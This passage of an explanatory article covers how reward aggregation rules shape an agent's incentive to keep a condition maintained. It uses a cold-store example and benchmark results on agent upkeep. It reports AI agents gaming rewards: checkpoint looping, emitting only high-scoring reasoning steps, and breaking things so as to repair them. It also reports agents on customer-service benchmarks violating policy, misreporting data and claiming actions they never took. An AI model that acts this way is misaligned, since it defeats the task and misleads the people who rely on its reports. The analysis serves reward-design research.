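| 5 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The adapted rewards add up to −4, the lowest state reward. On day 4 the adapted reward is 0 even though the store is two degrees out of range, because the worse lapse on day 3 already set the minimum. State augmentation therefore computes the original objective correctly, but it doesn't give the agent a new reason to recover.

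For many other rules, the agent can keep a short record of past rewards. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average returns with their variability, requires three numbers. In the worst case, the agent must keep the full list of past rewards, which grows with every step.

A two-step problem shows why the agent needs the record. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. The score is the lower of the two rewards. The best policy is to gamble after a 1 and take the 0 after a −1, which gives an expected score of −0.15. An earlier method without the record always takes the 0 and averages −0.5. The record accounts for only a small part of that gap, because always gambling, which doesn't require the record, would average −0.2.

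Nägele and colleagues also tried the method on larger problems. In a simulated lunar lander, they penalised one group of agents for their highest speed during the descent and another for the sum of their squared speeds. The first group consistently achieved a better trade-off between landing well and keeping the maximum speed down. Agents that traded 11 stock-market indices reached a Sharpe ratio of 13.3 in training when they maximised it exactly, compared with 10.5 when they used the usual approximation. In later test years, the ratios were 0.51 and 0.53, so the gain came from overfitting. In a task of simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, agents scored by the best diagram they found needed about half as many training steps as agents scored by the sum of their rewards.

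These results are encouraging for the recipe, but the tasks are all finite, and learning began slowly in some optimisation problems with runs of many hundreds of steps. The researchers suggest that this was because the agent received zero reward at almost every step. Learning would probably also begin slowly when upkeep is scored by its minimum, since the adapted reward is zero except on days that set a new low.

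Upkeep that never ends creates another problem, because most learning algorithms would discount the adapted rewards. "Run to ruin" would then score −0.06 at γ = 0.95, as it does under the discounted safety equation, and the manager would again choose it.

### Giving the agent a reason to recover

Since memory alone doesn't restore the incentive, a designer has to change the objective. The table applies four modified objectives to the warm store. The window covers the 30 days from today, and the small sum is 0.01 times the discounted sum at γ = 0.99.

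| Change | Restore at once | Restore after 30 days | Never restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the next-worst day when the worst ties | Best | Second | Worst |
| Restart the minimum over a moving window | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Add a small sum to the minimum | −3 | −3.78 | −6 |
| Require recovery within seven days | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Comparing the second-worst day is enough to favour immediate restoration, but the manager has to continue to the 32nd-worst day to distinguish a month's delay from permanent violation. This comparison is *lexicographic*, meaning that the first difference decides the ranking. One more day at three degrees is therefore worse than ten years at 2.9, because the length of the milder violation still doesn't count. The comparison also can't distinguish a one-degree lapse every tenth day from one every century, because both lists consist of −1 repeated forever.

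This rule also requires more computation. The manager has to remember every past violation, not just the worst. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates the result that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, so an agent has to work with a vector of values. If the agent compares expected values lexicographically, the slightest improvement in the first entry outweighs any loss in the others.

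A moving window no longer counts yesterday's lapse, so the manager has a reason to restore the store today. But if a repair takes a day to work, the store will be three degrees out today whatever the manager does, and every plan scores −3. The same is true tomorrow, so the manager can put off ordering the repair forever. Taking the minimum over all future days instead has the same fault. The window also excludes failures beyond its edge, so "Run to ruin" gets a perfect score until the breakdown is less than 30 days away.

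Fixed windows encourage the manager to bunch violations together. If the owner scores each calendar month by its worst day, then after a three-degree lapse on the first of the month, further lapses of up to three degrees that month don't lower the score.

Adding a small multiple of the sum avoids these traps because every extra warm day lowers the score, but it also lets the manager trade depth against duration. Suppose the only quick way to restore the store involves one day at four degrees out of range, while the slow way means another 30 days at three. With a weight of η on the sum, the scores are −4 − 4η and −3 − 78.1η, so the manager chooses the quick way if η is above about 0.0135. At η = 0.01 the store stays warm for a month, and at η = 0.02 it spends one day four degrees out of range and then recovers. The owner therefore has to decide how many degree-days are worth one degree of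 depth, which is the judgment that the pure minimum was meant to avoid.

### Recovery within a set time

A requirement to recover by a deadline permits short lapses but not long ones. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a system as resilient if, after a violation, it returns to compliance within time α and then stays compliant for at least time β. Without the second condition, a system could return to compliance for a moment, lapse again and still count as having recovered.

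If the result is only a pass or a fail, missing the deadline removes the incentive to recover, just as breaking a joint constraint does. The definition therefore comes with a two-part score: how early the system recovers relative to α, and how much longer than β it then complies. With a deadline of seven days, the system recovers six days early if restoration is immediate and 24 days late if it is delayed by the month. Never recovering scores worse still, so a manager who has missed the deadline still has an incentive to recover quickly.

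Recovering quickly from a violation often conflicts with staying compliant afterwards. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has drifted out of its lane. Sharp steering brings it back quickly but makes it overshoot and leave the lane again. Gentle steering takes longer but keeps it in the lane. The paper's controller computes the plans in which neither recovery time nor the duration of compliance can improve without worsening the other, rather than fixing their relative importance in advance. A separate rule chooses among these plans at each step.

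The cold store has the same conflict. A temporary patch might restore the temperature in one day and last ten, while a proper repair takes five days and lasts for years. If the owner requires the temperature to recover within three days and then stay in range for a week, the patch passes and the repair fails. A manager could keep patching forever, with the store out of range one day in every 11.

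A deadline also lets the agent use all the time available. In *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026) treat this as an advantage. The designer specifies a curve along which the safety margin must rise to reach zero exactly at the deadline, and the method then optimises the shape of the curve. In one simulation, a car was following another too closely and had 15 time units to restore a safe gap. The new controller took all 15, while two existing methods, which guarantee recovery by the deadline, finished early. When the researchers optimised the curve for control effort, the new controller used about 25% less effort than one of these methods and 65% less than the other.

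They also simulated vehicles merging at a roundabout, where the new method used the least energy in all three traffic patterns. The deadline was the estimated time at which the conflicting vehicle would reach the merging point, so recovering earlier had little value in itself. Earlier recovery is more valuable in a cold store because stock may deteriorate on every warm day. If the temperature is three degrees out of range and the manager lets it return steadily over the 30 days allowed, the store meets the requirement but accumulates about 45 degree-days of violation.

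The owner could base the deadline on how long the stock tolerates the temperature, but the cooling unit might not be powerful enough to meet it. The exact-time guarantee applies only if the controller can follow the curve within its physical limits. At the roundabout, the researchers therefore allowed deviations from the curve but penalised them, which gave the vehicle some incentive to recover even when it could not follow the curve exactly.

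## Rewarding the condition, its improvement, or only its final state

A designer who wants an agent to recover can also reward the recovery itself. Let D be the *deviation*, or distance from the target. In the cold store, this is the number of degrees out of range. The state reward used so far is −D. An *improvement reward* is the amount by which the deviation falls in one step, so the first is D₀ − D₁, the second is D₁ − D₂, and so on.

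The manager earns 2 if the store goes from three degrees out of range to one, and −2 if it goes from one to three. A day without change earns 0, even if the store is ten degrees out. Whether this is a poor reward for upkeep depends on how the designer adds it up.

### Why discounted improvement amounts to upkeep

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that animals compute reward from improvements in their internal state. An animal has a preferred state, which includes a certain temperature and blood sugar level. Its "drive" grows with its distance from that state, and the reward from food or warmth is the fall in drive it produces. The idea builds on Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

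They prove that, for any γ below 1, the behaviour that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of deviations. The sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later deviation appears twice. D₁ has a weight of −1 in the first bracket and γ in the second, D₂ has −γ and then γ², and so on. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

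The agent can't change the starting deviation, so it can only raise the total by lowering the later deviations.

The proof covers paths that end at the preferred state, but the same algebra works for maintenance that never ends, as long as the deviation stays bounded. If a run stops at step n with a deviation of Dₙ, the formula gains a final term of −γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ, which equals what the agent would lose if the deviation stayed at Dₙ forever. The agent therefore can't avoid the penalty for a remaining deviation by ending the run, as it could under the state reward −D, which stops when the run does.

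For a cold store that is in range just before day 0, the improvement total is −(1 − γ) times the discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, that is −0.096 for "Run worn", −0.147 for "Overhaul now" and −3.66 for "Run to ruin". At every discount factor, the plans rank in the same order as they do by discounted cost, so a manager with γ = 0.95 still chooses "Run to ruin".

Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts both investing and deferring. In one experiment, animals repeatedly received a cue followed by ethanol, which lowers body temperature. After several days, they began warming themselves at the cue, so their temperature rose above normal when no ethanol followed. A simulated agent learned the same response because it led to smaller deviations overall. The theory also predicts that an animal offered two things, one that reduces its deviation and one that increases it, will first take the one that reduces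 it, even if the order doesn't affect its final state.

The factor 1 − γ matters when the reward has other parts. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to keep two nutrients near a target by finding food. Its reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the target, minus small penalties for tilting and effort. At γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to penalizing the animal by the squared distance at each step, and at γ = 0.999 the equivalent penalty is a tenth as large. A designer who raises γ without scaling up the improvement reward therefore makes the condition matter less relative to tilting and effort.

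Runs lasted up to 60,000 steps, or 50 simulated minutes, and ended early if either nutrient left its permitted range. Animals with the same reward but different metabolisms reproduced three feeding patterns that biologists have recorded in nature.

### Without discounting, the path drops out

At γ = 1, all the deviations between the start and the end cancel, and the total over n steps is

D₀ − Dₙ.

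A store that goes 40 degrees out of range, stays there for a month and then returns loses 40 on the way out and earns 40 on the way back. Its total is 0, the same as a store that never left its range.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable. This conclusion holds for improvement rewards but not for state rewards. With the state reward −D, the undiscounted total for that month is −1,200, and the long-run average penalises recurring lapses.

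Their illustration obscures this difference. A walker has an hour to get from a drop-off point to a pickup point in the hills and wants to minimise the height summed over the path. Even if every moment has equal weight, this sum depends on the route, because an hour spent mostly in the valley has a lower sum than an hour spent mostly on a ridge. They write that the equally weighted sum depends only on the two end points, but that is true only of the net climb.

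They also say that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic. Any weights that fall over time penalize later deviations, but rewarding improvement matches rewarding upkeep exactly only if the weights are geometric. When improvement is rewarded, the weight on a deviation is the amount by which the discount weight falls at that step. Geometric weights fall by a fixed proportion, so these differences are proportional to the weights themselves. Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + κt) have differences that shrink roughly as 1/t², so an agent rewarded for improvement gives less weight to the distant future than one rewarded for the condition. The differences add up to 1, however, so the total stays finite for upkeep that never ends.

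Reward designers use the same cancellation deliberately. *Potential-based shaping* adds hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the added reward as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is a score for how promising a state is. If Φ is −D, the added reward is D − γD′, where D′ is the deviation after the step. Its discounted sum over an endless run is always D₀, so it has no effect on the agent's choices. The improvement reward D − D′ differs from it by −(1 − γ)D′, a small state reward. The incentive for upkeep in Keramati and Gutkin's theory therefore comes entirely from leaving out one factor of γ. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the conditions for shaping to be neutral: it must use the same discount factor as the main objective, and the potential must be zero at the end.

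### Averages and minimums of improvements

The long-run average of improvements is the limit of (D₀ − Dₙ)/n. If the deviation stays bounded, this limit is 0, so all three plans for the cold store tie, including the one that ends in ruin. The average is negative only if the deviation keeps growing at a steady rate, as in a store that warms by a degree a day forever.

Using bias as a tie-breaker solves the problem. The running total of improvements under "Run worn" is 0 on nine days out of ten and −1 on the tenth, so its bias is −0.1. The bias is 0 for the overhaul and −10 for ruin. These biases equal the long-run averages of the original state rewards. The discounted total of improvements approaches these values as γ approaches 1, but at γ = 1 it depends only on the end points.

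The minimum improvement is the largest single-step worsening, so maximizing it permits slow decay. Suppose the store warms by 0.1 degrees a day for 100 days and then stays ten degrees out of range forever. This plan scores −0.1, compared with −1 for "Run worn" and −3 for "Overhaul now", so the manager would choose the slow warming. An alarm that compares each day's temperature only with the previous day's would miss the same failure.

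### Breaking things to repair them

Improvement rewards cancel over a round trip only if the agent pays for making things worse. Suppose the owner pays for each degree of improvement and charges nothing for deterioration. A manager can then earn money by repeatedly letting the store warm up and cooling it again:

| Step | Deviation afterwards | State reward | Improvement, worsening charged | Improvement, worsening free |
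|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | −6 | 0 | 6 |

A manager who keeps the store in range throughout earns 0 under all three schemes. Discounting hardly reduces the incentive to break things, since the profit from doing so is still 5.88 at γ = 0.99.

A partial charge may not be enough either. If the owner charges a fraction c of the repair rate for deterioration, and the manager repairs the damage k steps later, the cycle is profitable whenever

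γᵏ > c.

At γ = 0.99, with repairs the next day, any charge below 99% of the repair rate leaves a profit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a navigation agent with a similar loophole, which circles one checkpoint forever to collect the reward for reaching it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for each milestone prevents repeated collection, though it can still change which runs the agent prefers. This works less well for maintenance, where the agent may have to make the same repair many times, so it is better to penalize deterioration by as much as the repair is rewarded.

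### Grading only the end state

Rewarding an agent with −Dₙ at the end of a task and nothing before gives it the same objective as rewarding undiscounted improvement, because the two totals differ only by the constant D₀. *HarnessMDP* (2026) similarly proves that, for agents built on language models, adding undiscounted improvements in a potential changes the expected end-of-task score only by a constant, provided the potential is zero at the end.

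An owner who inspects the cold store only on day 98 finds it in range under all three plans. On day 99, it is one degree out of range under "Run worn" but in range under "Run to ruin", although the unit fails permanently the next day under "Run to ruin".

An unannounced inspection is much better. Suppose each day has a chance of 1 − γ of being inspection day, if the inspector hasn't come yet. The expected deviation on that day is

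(1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

which is the quantity that the discounted improvement reward subtracts from D₀. Discounted improvement is therefore the same as grading the final state on a date that the agent can't predict.

Grading only the end state is also adequate if lapses leave a permanent trace in it. If vaccines spoil whenever the store is warm, counting the usable doses at the end measures the whole run. Nägele and colleagues rely on the same principle when they augment the state. The intermediate terms in their adapted rewards also cancel to leave a final score, but that score includes a record of past rewards.

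Most training of language-model agents uses end-of-task rewards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on assigning credit for an outcome to individual actions. Agent runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and the reward is "sparse and terminal". In one software-engineering setup, the average run took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments). Zhang's main concern is that an early wrong action gets the same credit or blame as dozens of correct ones after it. In maintenance tasks, training therefore reinforces a lapse along with everything else if the agent repairs it before the end.

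Some designs add rewards along the way. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents with a final reward plus 0.1 for each successful tool call and −0.1 for each failed one, discounted at γ = 0.99. The added rewards give the agent something to learn from when every attempt at a task fails and gets a final reward of 0. But they measure whether calls work, not whether they improve anything. Under this formula, a successful call followed by another successful call that undoes it would earn 0.2 before discounting.

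Changing the aggregation rule can remove some loopholes. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained a language model to solve problems using a separate model's score for each reasoning step. With summed scores, the model learned to produce only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. Using the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum avoided this.

### What a final grade misses

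Grading only the final state can miss whether an agent maintained a condition along the way. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an agent solves a task if the conversation ends with the database in a state equivalent to a predefined target, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). The agent must also maintain the condition of following company policy throughout the conversation, but the final database may not show whether it did.

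In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reexamined the successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. They disqualified runs with violations such as breaking a policy, misreporting data or claiming actions the agent hadn't taken. Their policy test works like a minimum over time, since a single violation at any point disqualifies the run. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained violations. The share of tasks that a model completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%. GPT-5 judged most of the violations, so these figures depend partly on its judgment.

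Other tests give very different figures because they count different things. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on a later version of the benchmark. Across all of that model's runs, the most common violation was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which may be harmless. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised side effects in 12.8% of successful runs.

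### Tests of upkeep over a long run

Few benchmarks score a condition throughout a long run. Most of these compare trained models without varying the training reward, so they can't show whether end-of-task rewards cause lapses.

The largest direct comparison of final and continuous scoring comes from software. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request built on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results. An attempt passed the final-state measure if all the tests passed after request 20. It passed the strict measure if every request also succeeded at its own step and no test that had passed later failed. The table shows five of the models.

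| Model | Final state | Strict | Chains in which a working test broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, the models passed 51% of chains when graded on the final state and 39% on the strict measure. Grading only the final state therefore missed about a fifth of the attempts that had a lapse. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash swap ranks between the two measures, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

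Most lapses here show up in the final grade because the agents seldom repair them. Depending on the model, only 14–33% of failed tests passed again, and requests starting from broken code failed about twice as often as those starting from working code. A cold store can return to its temperature range after a lapse without such lasting effects, so a final inspection would miss more lapses.

Cuadron and Gupta also told agents when a request had failed and gave them one chance to repair it. This raised the average final-state score from 51% to 59%, but the share of chains in which a test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. An owner who cares only about the finished code should want agents to have this chance, while one whose customers use the software throughout has to weigh the repairs against the extra breakages.

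A single formula can cover both averages and final grades. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, tested 20 models on 100 tasks, each based on a stretch of a real project's history averaging 233 days and 71 changes. The agents worked in up to 20 rounds. After each round i, the code received a score aᵢ, from −1 if every test that passed at the start had broken to 1 if the code had fully caught up with the real project. The overall score is

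(γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

where N is the number of rounds. Here γ is at least 1, the reverse of discounting, so later rounds count more. At γ = 1 the score is the plain average, and as γ grows it approaches the score of the final round.

For example, at γ = 1, code that scores 0.5 in all 20 rounds gets an overall score of 0.5, while code that scores 0 for 19 rounds and 1 in the last gets 0.05. At γ = 2, the two overall scores are almost equal, because the last round has about half the total weight. At higher values of γ, the code that worked only at the end scores higher. In the experiments, raising γ improved the rankings of the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models and lowered those of the MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models.

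Chen and colleagues also counted the tasks in which no working test ever broke. Most models managed this in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, managed it in more than half.

Both benchmarks mix upkeep with achievement, because the agents have to add features while keeping old ones working. Vending-Bench 2, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) cites as a test of sustained operation, scores coherence over a simulated year. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) comes closer to pure upkeep. It asked language models to keep simulated bodily needs near a target for 100 steps. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and random changes also moved the level. The model was then shown a reward for consumption and, separately, a penalty for being too far from the target.

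Both models mostly succeeded with one need, but with two independent needs they both sometimes drove one need far beyond its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, which earned a reward of 325 and a penalty of nearly 110,000. This behaviour made no sense under the stated rewards, so a better aggregation rule alone would not have prevented it.

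This is weak evidence about current agents. The experiment tested only two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each task ten times per model. The researchers published examples of failures but no overall success rates.
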